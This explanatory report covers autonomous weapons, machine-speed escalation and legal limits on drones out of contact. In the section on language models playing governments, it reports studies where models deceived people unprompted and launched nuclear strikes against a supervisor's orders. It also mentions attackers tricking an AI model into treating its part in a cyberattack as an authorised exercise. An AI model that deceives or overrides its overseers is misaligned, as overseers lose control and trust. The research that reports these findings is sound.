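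After the crash, the exchanges could also cancel the worst trades and return the money, but no one can undo a sinking. A government can accept that it was an accident and ask for compensation, but only if it believes the other side's explanation. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement in which militaries would share information about the AI systems they deploy. It would be modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between US and Soviet ships. The agreement could make an explanation easier to believe after the clash in the example, but it would not have stopped the missiles.

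A market crash also gives people a reason to reverse it, because they can profit by buying absurdly cheap shares, which pushes prices back up. The five-second pause gave those buyers time to arrive. Sinking a ship gives nobody a similar profit motive to restore peace, and it may make people angry enough to demand revenge.

On the other hand, missiles take time to arrive and ships run out of them, whereas trading orders cost almost nothing and arrive almost at once. In the example, four ships with eight missiles each would have to stop after 32 shots, whatever their software recommended. These limits could therefore end a clash between machines before it became a war, if no other forces joined in.

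The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania argues that militaries should learn from the safeguards that financial regulators added after the crash, such as circuit breakers for individual shares. One side could build similar limits into its own weapons before launch, but it couldn't impose them on the enemy.

### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, used a wargame to explore whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast. The game was set in a future in which China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counter its power. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines, and changed the settings to signal resolve.

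The speed of the machines led to inadvertent escalation, where a conflict grows without any government choosing to enlarge it. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring. Instead, the fighting grew until people died, which Wong says made it "a different game".

The signalling is worrying because it gives players a reason to delegate just when the danger is greatest. Handing more decisions to machines makes a player's threat more believable because it makes backing down harder. But if both sides do this, neither can easily stop a mistake. The enemy's machines may also misread the signal, since RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting human signals, especially signals that a country wants to calm things down.

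RAND's report, which it called exploratory, describes a single wargame. No real autonomous weapons took part, so the simulated machines escalated as the people involved thought real ones would. The game can help planners find a problem they hadn't considered, but it can't show how often that problem would occur.

### Language models playing governments

Researchers can repeat a simulated crisis many times by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders. The best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues (2024), is now mainly of historical interest because its models are so old. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Countries could choose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for a step towards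 peace to 60 for nuclear escalation.

Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all of them escalated at first, some suddenly and without a clear pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training in which people reward better answers.

People can be aggressive in wargames too, so such results need a human comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on how to respond but differed considerably in the specific actions they chose.

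The concern also applies to newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including some trained to reason step by step. In simulations, better reasoning did not stop models from taking catastrophic actions and deceiving people without being told to, or from sometimes launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

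In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The conflict grew faster when both sides found each other's threats believable, although believable threats are supposed to deter. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

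Elbaum and Panter, both at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, tested whether simple changes could make a model less aggressive. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed its temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The other changes added fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

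| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1, original instructions) | 6.37 | |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Tell the model to weigh its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Tell the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

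With the last change, the model never used nuclear weapons in ten runs. Without any changes, each country averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per run, or about six in total across eight countries and ten runs.

This is encouraging, because it suggests that some of the aggression in earlier studies came from how researchers set up the models. But the test covered only one small model, and the countries still escalated somewhat under every change. It also did not measure whether they achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A low temperature also carries a risk, because it makes a model more consistent. That reduces violence if violence is an unlikely choice but increases it if violence is the most likely one. In a separate study that Elbaum and Panter describe, Jensen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for seven models and still found that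 some escalated far more than others.

A language model advising a government is also different from a drone choosing a target. In the simulations by Rivera and by Elbaum and Panter, each turn represented a whole day, so they provide no evidence that machines would escalate within seconds. They are more relevant to decisions after a clash, if leaders ask an AI how to respond to the sinking of ships. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that automated warfare leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. They also accept that advanced AI might prevent some wars, because it could be less prone to the emotions and errors that lead people to misjudge an enemy.

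### Why machines might restrain a conflict

Arkin's point that an expendable robot can hold its fire also applies when machines fight each other. A navy could let an uncrewed ship take the first missile and fire back only after a person had confirmed the attack. Cheap machines weaken the pressure to "use them or lose them", since losing one small drone is little reason to start a war. The pressure returns if the whole swarm is at risk and the navy has no other defense.

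Losing a drone also kills nobody, which can make it easier for leaders to hold back. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone. President Trump cancelled a retaliatory attack at the last moment, saying it would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

But leaders may take more risks when they have no crews to lose. Altmann and Sauer think uncrewed weapons make it politically easier to use force. They also think cheap swarms give each side a reason to attack first, because swarms are hard to defend against. Players in RAND's game suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. An enemy that attacks a crewed ship knows it will probably face retaliation for the deaths.

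Uncrewed ships could make each armed incident less likely to lead to war but also make incidents more common, and these effects could partly cancel out. Nobody knows the real numbers, but as an invented example, suppose two rivals with crewed ships have ten armed incidents in a decade, each with a 5% chance of leading to war. The chance of at least one war is about 40%. If uncrewed ships cut the risk per incident to 1% but lead to a hundred incidents, the chance rises to about 63%. With only thirty incidents, it would fall to about 26%.

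Human crews can also spread a mistake quickly. In October 1904 a Russian fleet in the North Sea mistook British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats. Once some ships opened fire, others joined in. The fleet killed two fishermen and hit one of its own cruisers. Britain and Russia came close to war, but having weeks to calm down helped them avoid it. They agreed to an international inquiry, and Russia paid compensation.

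People often cite Cold War false alarms as proof that humans are safer than machines. Scharre's main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer showed five incoming US missiles in September 1983. Petrov knew the warning system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Radar operators also told him they saw nothing, so he reported a false alarm. Engineers could easily program a machine to wait for the radar, but it would be harder to program in Petrov's judgment that an attack with only five missiles made little sense.

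People have also nearly made the wrong choice. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, US ships were trying to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, may have stopped him by refusing to agree. A second machine could check the first in this way only if it didn't make the same mistakes.

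Another advantage of human judgement, according to Scharre, is that a commander can tell a crew, "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war," and trust them to work out what that means. Older software needed an exact rule, such as a speed or distance at which to fire. Language models can interpret a vague order, but the models in *AI Arms and Influence* also escalated, and the taboo on nuclear weapons did not appear to restrain them.

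A flash war might also stay non-nuclear because governments have good reasons not to let machines make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that an enemy could manipulate the data such a machine relied on, and that there are no nuclear wars to train it on. The lack of examples is a problem for conventional swarms too. Developers can have a swarm fight copies of itself millions of times, but they can't test it against the enemy's swarm until the two meet in battle.

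## Can people keep control by setting limits before launch?

The main reply to the argument about speed is that people don't need to keep up with a machine if they have already decided what it may do. An officer who has no time to think during an attack may have had a week to plan it. Some governments make this case. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey referred to functions that a machine performs within limits a person has authorised beforehand. Turkey told the UN's expert group not to take "control" to mean constant, direct human control.

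The UN expert group on autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) listed four such limits in its December 2025 draft: types of target, duration, area and number of attacks. The draft also asks that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or that the weapon disable itself. The ICRC (2026) wants similar limits in a treaty, but a UN conference in November 2026 did not agree to start negotiating one (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

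### How each limit works and fails

Engineers limit the type of target with a target profile, which describes targets by features that sensors can measure, such as the shape of a tank or the signal of a particular radar. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) recommends limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships. A tank will almost always still be a military target when the weapon reaches it. But a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a military target only while they are using it, and a profile that matches it would also match similar trucks full of people fleeing.

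An enemy can escape a narrow target profile by changing its radar's signal, or exploit the profile with a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar. A broader profile would match more altered radars but also more civilian ones. A narrow profile also doesn't help if people choose the wrong type of target. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had a narrow profile for propane tanks.

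Planners limit where a weapon can operate by storing a boundary in it before launch. They can add a no-strike list of places inside that boundary, such as schools and hospitals. Both limits depend on the weapon's estimate of its own position. If false navigation signals shift that estimate by 2 kilometres, the weapon will stay inside a boundary that is 2 kilometres from the real one. SIPRI's *Limits on autonomy in weapon systems* (2020) also describes keeping civilians out with exclusion zones at sea or barriers and warnings on land. These measures work much better around a minefield than in a city.

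A time limit is the simplest kind of limit, because it needs only a clock, which works without a radio link. It keeps a drone from acting on a commander's information after that information is too old. But the limit doesn't adjust when new information arrives, and a drone may run out of time just before a real target appears.

A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage even if every other safeguard fails. A drone that destroys itself on impact can attack only once. For a swarm of 20 such drones, a limit below 20 is harder to enforce because the drones have to share a count. If jamming cuts them off from one another, each might act as though the swarm still had attacks left. A commander could instead arm only six of them, but if four of those six crashed, only two armed drones would be left.

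Recalling the drones requires a communications link. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for putting legal limits on machines. In that system, an order to stop takes effect only when it reaches the device, so a drone that is out of contact has to disable itself. The ICRC wants weapons that nobody can switch off to have a self-destruct or similar mechanism, plus a backup that deactivates them. The backup could be a battery that runs flat, after which the warhead can't explode. If the main mechanism fails 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 drones stays dangerous. An independent backup that also fails 5% of the time cuts this to about 5%.

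The strictest rule is to hold fire whenever the link is lost. This keeps a person in charge of every attack, but it also lets an enemy with a good jammer stop all attacks. Wood and colleagues explain that some companies and countries are instead building onboard AI that takes over when the link fails so that the mission can continue. A military could compromise by letting a drone without a link attack only specific objects that a person had approved before launch.

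### Twenty drones for half an hour

A hypothetical mission shows how the limits work together. A commander wants to destroy an enemy's air-defence radars so that aircraft can pass safely. Twenty drones, each with one warhead, will search an area of 10 by 10 kilometres for 30 minutes. The commander expects jamming to cut their link to the commander, so lets them attack without asking for approval.

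Close supervision would take a lot of people even with a good link. SIPRI quotes a formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. That makes 41 people for these 20 drones.

| Question | Decision before launch | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| What may the drones attack? | Two types of military radar, which they recognise by signal | The enemy switches on a decoy |
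| Where? | Anywhere in the square except within 300 metres of the school on the map | A mobile radar parks beside another building where children are sheltering |
| Is the radar's crew still fighting? | Yes, if the radar is transmitting | The crew surrenders but leaves it on |
| Until when? | For 30 minutes, after which the drones disable themselves | A ceasefire begins after 20 |

A radar truck driving at 40 kilometres per hour could cross the square in 15 minutes. If it parked 100 metres from the school on the map, the drones would not attack it. That would protect the children, but the enemy could also hide radars there. If the children had moved to a church hall that wasn't on the list, the drones could attack a radar right beside them.

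A surrender is even harder to plan for. The ICRC says there is no single agreed way to surrender, and that some states take a white flag to mean only a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it to a sensor. For such reasons, the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. These drones target radars, but radars have crews, and a sensor that detects only radio signals can't detect a white flag. If the crew knew the drones were coming, they could switch the radar off and walk away.

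If a ceasefire began after 20 minutes, drones out of contact could keep attacking for another ten. A commander who knew talks were close could set a limit of 15 minutes, but the drones might then miss some of the radars.

In the ICRC's view, the commander must judge before launch whether every attack the drones might make would be lawful, anywhere in the square and at any point in the half hour, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This includes attacks on radars that nobody has found yet. The ICRC does accept that, when weighing each radar's military value against the risk to civilians, the commander may consider the radar's role in the whole air-defence system.

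The risk that something important changes grows with both area and time. Suppose a local change that would make an attack wrong, such as children moving into a new shelter, happens on average once in every 500 square-kilometre-hours (one square kilometre for 500 hours, or 500 square kilometres for one hour). If such changes are independent, then

chance of at least one change = 1 − e^(−area × time ÷ 500)

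with the area in square kilometres and the time in hours.

| Search area | Time | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 km | 30 minutes | 2.5% |
| 10 × 10 km | 30 minutes | 10% |
| 10 × 10 km | 2 hours | 33% |
| 20 × 20 km | 30 minutes | 33% |
| 20 × 20 km | 2 hours | 80% |

Most of these changes would do no harm, because a drone would also have to attack where the change happened. But the risk from a ceasefire depends on time, not on area.

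More time also allows more attacks. If the drones attack at a steady rate, doubling the time doubles both the number of attacks and the average age of the information they are based on, so the expected number of attacks based on outdated information roughly quadruples. It only doubles if the commander caps the total number of attacks.

### Actions that can be undone

Some writers want stricter limits on actions that can't be undone. The Cipher Brief piece calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from uncontained ones. Oktenli's Modern War Institute proposal similarly requires a pause before serious, irreversible actions but not before low-stakes ones.

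Under such a rule, the 20 drones could search, move and jam radars by themselves. The effect of jamming largely ends when the drone stops transmitting, so a mistake would usually do less harm than an explosion would. Jamming might also be enough for the mission. If the aircraft need ten minutes to cross the area, the commander may only have to blind the radars for that long.

Reversible actions can still have permanent results. Jamming an airport's radar for five minutes could contribute to a collision, and an enemy might take any jamming as the start of an attack. In the 49-second naval clash, a radar lock and a harmless decoy led the other side's software to fire a missile.

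Oktenli describes a related problem, in which steps that each look harmless can add up to serious harm. A drone may have permission to move, to scan and to share what it finds. If all 20 drones use those permissions to gather around one neutral ship, its captain may reasonably fear an attack. Checking one action at a time would miss this, so the software would also need limits on the combined result, such as how many drones may follow the same ship.

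An enemy might also trick the machine into acting as if it had permission. Oktenli cites a cyberattack, disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers tricked an AI model into treating its part in the attack as an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli's pause would therefore be enforced by a mechanism outside the AI. Blycha and colleagues describe such a mechanism in more detail. Before launch, a planner's rules are loaded onto a separate chip in the drone, which blocks any manoeuvre that breaks them, with or without a communications link.

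The paper uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as its example and leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. The design is a plausible way to enforce a boundary or a time limit, since a chip can check position and time without help from the AI. Checking that an object is an enemy radar is much harder, because the chip would need its own sensors and recognition software, and a decoy that fooled the AI might fool them too.

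### Keeping a record

If people can't oversee the drones during a mission, they can still review the mission afterwards. The Space Review article proposes "deferred accountability" for spacecraft that lose contact. The spacecraft would keep a log of every decision it made alone. Nobody could secretly change the log, and the chain of command would audit it once contact returned. In the system Blycha and colleagues describe, the drone also sends back its records when it reconnects, and each record is tied to the set of rules in force at the time.

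If one of the 20 drones hits a radar beside the church hall, the log could show which officer approved the mission, which software version was running and when someone last updated the no-strike list. If the list was three weeks old, investigators could find out who should have updated it, and the commander could correct it before the next launch. But the log could not have stopped the attack. Beforehand, it could only make the commander more careful, because the commander would know that someone would read it.

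Logs are especially hard to keep on drones that explode. The drone would have to send its record to a base or another drone before impact. Jamming might block that transmission, and sending it could reveal the drone's position. Even if the log survives, it may show that the software gave an object a score of 0.93 for looking like a radar, but not why a program trained on thousands of pictures gave that score.

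The amount of data is another problem. If each drone logged 300 small decisions a minute, the mission would produce 180,000 entries. Software would have to select which entries a person saw, as with the thousands of plans in the Air Force's DASH experiments, so the reviewer might depend on a machine's judgement just as the operator did.

### What tests can and can't prove

To set sensible limits, a commander needs a good idea of how the drones will behave within them, which comes mainly from tests. But a drone that makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 20 attacks would have an 18% chance of including at least one mistake. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an error.

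These figures hold only if the battlefield resembles the trials. An enemy will try to make it different, for example by mounting a radar on a bus or putting a fake one on a roof. Once the enemy finds a trick that works, it can keep using it, probably on all 20 drones if they share the same software. The average error rate in the trials would then be a very poor predictor of the error rate in combat.

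SIPRI wrote in 2020 that an intelligent enemy could easily trick autonomous systems, and that these systems could not adapt to situations their programmers had not foreseen. AI has improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence about what current software can recognise. But the enemy also has better AI and can use it to design decoys. SIPRI's more basic point was that engineers can't predict how a system will behave in every situation, and this doesn't depend on the technology of 2020.

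Testers can reduce the problem by having a team act as the enemy and try to fool the drones. They can also vary the weather, light and jamming, all of which the ICRC says users must understand before launch. The Cipher Brief article, which supports faster military AI, also calls for this kind of testing and says the evidence doesn't yet exist for most of the autonomous systems that militaries are fielding or considering.

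Engineers can sometimes replace trials with mathematical proof. They might prove that a program will never send a firing signal after 30 minutes or when its position reading is outside the square. The proof covers every possible input, including ones nobody thought to test, but the weapon could still fire outside the square if its position reading is false. Proof also works only for rules that people can state exactly. "Never attack a civilian radar" isn't exact enough, because nobody can list every combination of camera and radio data that a civilian radar might produce. Proof is therefore much better suited to limits on time and area than to the learned software that recognises targets.

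Updating or retraining a drone's learned software in the field may also change how it recognises targets, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Blycha and colleagues propose that the system regularly check which version it is running and lose its permission to act after an unauthorised change. Under the CCW GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission limits without human involvement, including through learning during a mission.

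The ICRC argues that people can predict the behaviour of complex swarms only as probabilities. It concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them illegal. But relying on probabilities doesn't by itself make a weapon indiscriminate. Gunners also use them to predict where shells will land, and have fired enough shells to know how widely they scatter. The ICRC's argument is strongest for a swarm whose behaviour changes when it meets an enemy, because nobody has reliable probabilities for what it will do then.

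### Mines, missiles and searching drones

People have long used weapons that act after human control ends. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, because a person puts them in place and something else sets them off. The ICRC doesn't count a missile as autonomous if it only locks on to a target that someone has already chosen.

| Weapon | What a person chooses | What determines the final target | Time without control |
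|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | An exact place | Whoever or whatever presses on it | Up to decades |
| Homing missile | One particular target | The person's choice, which the missile tries to follow | Seconds or minutes |
| Searching drone | A type of target, an area and a time | Software that compares what it finds with the target profile | Minutes or hours |

Before a missile is launched, somebody has seen or detected a particular target, although the missile can still follow the wrong object. The user of a searching drone may never have seen what it will attack. In that respect the drone is like a mine, except that it searches for its target. A fence and warning signs can keep people away from a minefield, but they are little use against a drone that can attack anywhere in an area of 100 square kilometres.

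The drone can be far more selective than a mine, and its user can give it a much shorter life, but its user has to foresee much more. Suppose 20 mines each react to pressure on one square metre of ground and last ten years. Together they cover less than 2 square-kilometre-hours, while the drones cover 50 in their half hour. These figures don't measure which is more dangerous, since a mine may kill anyone who steps on it while a drone should ignore most of what it detects.

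Weapons that search for targets are not new. The Harpy drone could hunt radars decades ago, and Wood and colleagues mention long-range anti-ship missiles that can select a particular ship from a group. AI widens the choice of targets. A radar reveals its position by transmitting, and a warship looks very different from most civilian vessels, but to attack a truck or a person, software has to tell them from others that look almost the same. The ICRC says militaries still generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always under live supervision, but it worries that the range of targets is growing.

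According to SIPRI, longer missions also need tighter limits: a narrower target profile, a smaller area and better ways for the weapon to shut itself down. A drone that patrolled 100 square kilometres of sea for 90 days would cover 4,320 times as many square-kilometre-hours as the 20 drones in the example. The commander's information from launch would soon be out of date. A navy could program the drone to surface once a day for renewed permission and to hold fire if no answer came.

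## What do law and military policy require when there is no time to ask?

Armed forces must follow the laws of war even when they use a drone that nobody can contact. These laws, also called international humanitarian law, contain very little about autonomous weapons apart from mines, and they place all the duties on people. According to the ICRC, a machine can carry out technical tasks, but people must decide whether an attack is lawful and answer for that decision.

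An attacker's main duties appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it, but the ICRC also treats the duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed:

- **Distinction:** Attack only combatants and military objectives. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are protected, and so are civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting.
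- **Proportionality:** Don't attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- **Precautions:** Do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other two rules.

None of these duties requires a person to approve each shot, and none sets a minimum time for thinking. When time is short, what they require depends largely on what is "feasible". A ship's crew with seven seconds to stop a missile can't check much. But the navy had months to decide which objects the ship's software should treat as threats, and investigators could ask whether it did that work properly. Speed therefore shifts most of the precautions to before the attack but doesn't remove the duty to take them.

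Losing contact with a drone leaves a bigger gap. An attacker who learns that the target is a school must call off the attack, but an attacker with no link to the drone will never learn this. The duty would then require less of attackers who know less about their targets. Treating the choice of weapon as a precaution could partly close the gap. If a unit could easily have used a drone with a fibre-optic cable that let a pilot see the target, sending one with no link might break the rule.

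### When does an attack begin?

Lawyers disagree about whether an attack by an autonomous weapon starts when a person activates the weapon or when the weapon selects a target. They also disagree about whether a weapon that strikes several targets carries out one attack or several. The ICRC argues that engaging each target counts as a separate attack, and that all these attacks begin at activation. It points to a treaty on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

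Under this view, the officer who launched the 20 radar-hunting drones in the last section would start up to 20 attacks at once and have to judge them all before launch. If each attack instead began when a drone selected a radar, the legal duties would arise when nobody could carry them out.

Counting the attacks separately matters for proportionality. Suppose 19 of the radars stand alone, but attacking the twentieth, a minor radar, would probably kill 30 people sheltering beside it. If the whole mission counted as a single attack, a planner might argue that destroying 20 radars justified 30 deaths. If the strike on each radar counts as a separate attack, the planner has to justify those deaths by the destruction of one minor radar.

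The ICRC accepts judgments made before launch only under strict limits. It says that deciding who is a combatant or what is a military objective depends on context and values, so no formula can fully replace that judgment. Some scholars are more permissive. Jurist's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, quotes Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, who found no rules that "necessarily preclude a degree of reliance on machines". The two positions are compatible when the target is a radar in an empty desert, but they are much harder to reconcile when it is a person in a city, because that person's status can change as soon as they drop a rifle.

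*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that the law treats every attack as the result of a separate decision, whereas a swarm's attack can come from many sensors and machines interacting. It also says that nobody can predict learned software's choices as fully as the law requires. This second claim overstates the law, which requires feasible precautions, not perfect foresight. A pilot who bombs a bridge can't be certain that no civilian will drive onto it. The point about swarms is stronger, because a commander who doesn't know how the drones will influence one another may be unable to say what attack they are authorising.

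### Is a final click worth anything?

Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, defend relying on human judgment before launch. In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, published in Small Wars Journal, they imagine a commander who lets a weapon attack armoured vehicles for one hour, under limits much like those on the radar-hunting drones. They doubt that having a second person press "approve" at the last moment would add much, particularly if that person had been awake for 18 hours and was under fire.

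They support this with a comparison from John Murray, the former head of US Army Futures Command. A young soldier could qualify as a tank gunner by telling friend from foe on 80% of a set of flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. But the two figures come from different tests, and 80% was a pass mark, so many gunners may have done better. More accurate software could also make more mistakes in total if it judged more vehicles. A gunner who judged ten at 80% accuracy would make two mistakes on average, while software that judged 1,000 at 98.8% would make 12.

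If the software did better than a soldier on the same pictures, that would be a good reason to use it as a precaution, perhaps to warn a gunner who was about to fire at a friendly tank. It would not settle the legal issue of whether to drop human approval, because that depends on mistakes that flash cards don't test, such as failing to notice a surrender.

Those who want a person to be able to intervene disagree about how much intervention is enough. Winter's commentary in Jurist describes proposals ranging from being able to cancel or change an attack to keeping the weapon under direct control "at all times". Winter prefers the strict end of that range, mainly because AI can pick up biases from its training data, such as treating every man of military age as a fighter.

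A rule requiring direct control at all times would clearly ban a drone from attacking while out of contact. It would also ban the automatic mode of a warship's Phalanx gun, unless it made an exception for defences. A rule requiring "sufficient time for deliberation" would have the same effect on the gun, although it might allow a slow drone with a good link. The weaker proposals would allow more weapons, but a right to cancel an attack is little use if the attack takes two seconds.

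### Who answers for a target nobody saw?

Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the laws of war, is a leading defender of the view that commanders remain liable under existing law. On this view, people who deploy an autonomous weapon are responsible for the damage it does and for the checks they should have made beforehand. The ICRC's position that a person always makes the decision to launch supports the main step in this argument.

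Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. If jamming cuts the link, nobody sees the target, and it may be impossible to find out what the drone detected. A commander whose drone kills people in a way nobody could foresee is therefore unlikely to face prosecution.

Both sides are right about some cases. These three invented ones all end with a drone killing civilians while out of contact:

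| What the commander did | Main evidence | Chance of convicting the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the drone into a crowded market, knowing that it attacked anyone it detected | The order, the map and the test reports | Good, because the intent was there at launch |
| Used a no-strike list that was three weeks old | The date on the list | Poor, because carelessness is usually not enough for a war crime |
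| Followed every rule, but the software mistook a bus for a missile launcher | The drone's log, if it survived | Almost none |

The commander never saw the victims in any of these cases. Schmitt's argument works well for the first case, where a prosecutor can prove intent from documents written before launch, and the reply is strongest for the third. In the second, a military court could still punish the commander for neglecting a duty, even if an international court did not treat the deaths as a war crime.

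Repeated use creates a further difficulty. Suppose a drone has a 10% chance of hitting civilians by mistake each time it is launched. A commander who launches 50, one at a time, has a better than 99% chance of hitting civilians at least once. The commander could be almost certain that the campaign would kill civilians in error, yet honestly expect each launch to go well. A rule about the weapon's error rate would address this more directly than looking for intent in any single attack.

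Castellanos-Jankiewicz's main example is the Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, because the operators chose a type of target and not the people who died. But people also chose the petrol station, and investigators can ask what military reason those people had without knowing what the drone's sensors detected.

A state can also be responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no one can prove that a particular officer meant to kill civilians. State responsibility covers more of the third case, at least in principle, although a government at war may refuse to pay or even to admit that the drone was its own. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. That liability could reach the people who know most about how the software fails, though the companies would probably answer that they didn't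 decide where to use it.

### American policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each shot. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and situation, so it may be enough for a person to choose the target type, area and duration an hour before an attack.

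The directive's 2023 text also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. It handles speed partly by exempting from this review some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks. For a drone out of contact, the main safeguard is that it must end the attack if it can't stay within the time and area the commander intended.

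Three members of the House of Representatives, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, proposed to add to this on 17 July 2026. Their bipartisan bill, H.R. 9729, is called the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act. It would supplement the directive, not replace it. The Small Wars Journal article describes its main provisions, which would affect the two difficult cases differently:

| Provision | If the machine is out of contact | If the machine is faster than its supervisor |
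|---|---|---|
| Any use of force with autonomous or AI-enabled systems stays under human command responsibility | Applies | Applies |
| The Pentagon identifies who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force | Someone can authorise the attack, but can't supervise or end it | The supervisor may be too late to do anything |
| Intentionally lethal uses need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" | Approval before launch might be enough | Approval before launch might be enough |
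| For five years after the bill becomes law, a second source that isn't purely AI must verify targets | Easy for a fixed target, hard for one the drone finds later | Possible only if someone checks before the attack |
| Missile defences and other defences against incoming weapons are exempt | Such defences may still fire | Removes many of the fastest cases |

Wesley and Poynton think the word "or" in the third provision leaves room for people to exercise judgment at different points, and they welcome this. Someone who wanted a person to check each target would see it as a loophole, because a single approval at launch might satisfy the law for every attack that followed.

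The requirement for a second source could be stricter in practice. An analyst can check a fixed radar against a satellite photograph before launch. But if a drone with no link finds a truck 20 minutes into its flight, the second source would have to be on board and could not rely on AI alone. The bill would prevent most attacks on moving targets by drones out of contact if Congress meant the requirement to apply to each target, but it would change much less if checking a type of target in advance were enough.

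Vice President JD Vance took a stricter line than the directive, at least in words, when he told graduating Air Force cadets in May 2026 that people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. Wesley and Poynton share this moral instinct but argue that people can make that decision well before the final second.

### A supplier's refusal

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 raised the possibility of a limit from outside law and military policy. The two sides were partly talking about different weapons. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons in general, as long as AI remained unreliable, while Emil Michael's examples for the Pentagon were defences against incoming weapons. H.R. 9729 would also exempt such defences.

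If a supplier refuses to provide software for a weapon, that limit holds even when there is no radio link or no time to consult anyone during an attack. But it applies only to that company's products, and the military can look for another supplier or build its own software. The company can also change its mind without asking voters or other governments.

### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine's ban on letting AI make the final choice in attacks on people is simpler than the American rule. It applies to drones of any speed, and it covers a drone that has lost contact because a person has to choose the target before the link fails. The drawback is that some jammed drones will return or crash without attacking.

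The rule would not stop software from choosing which Russian drone to shoot down. How the rule applies to a truck, which is an object but usually has a driver, is unclear. The reported 2024 test near Chasiv Yar suggests that officials may also allow exceptions or fail to enforce the rule.

Russia rejects new rules for weapons with AI. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the laws of war already apply fully to them, according to the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing case for further restrictions and thought such weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It agreed that human control was important, but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. Under this position, a state could decide that launching a drone with a list of targets was enough control, so there would be no clear limit on a machine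 that nobody can reach.

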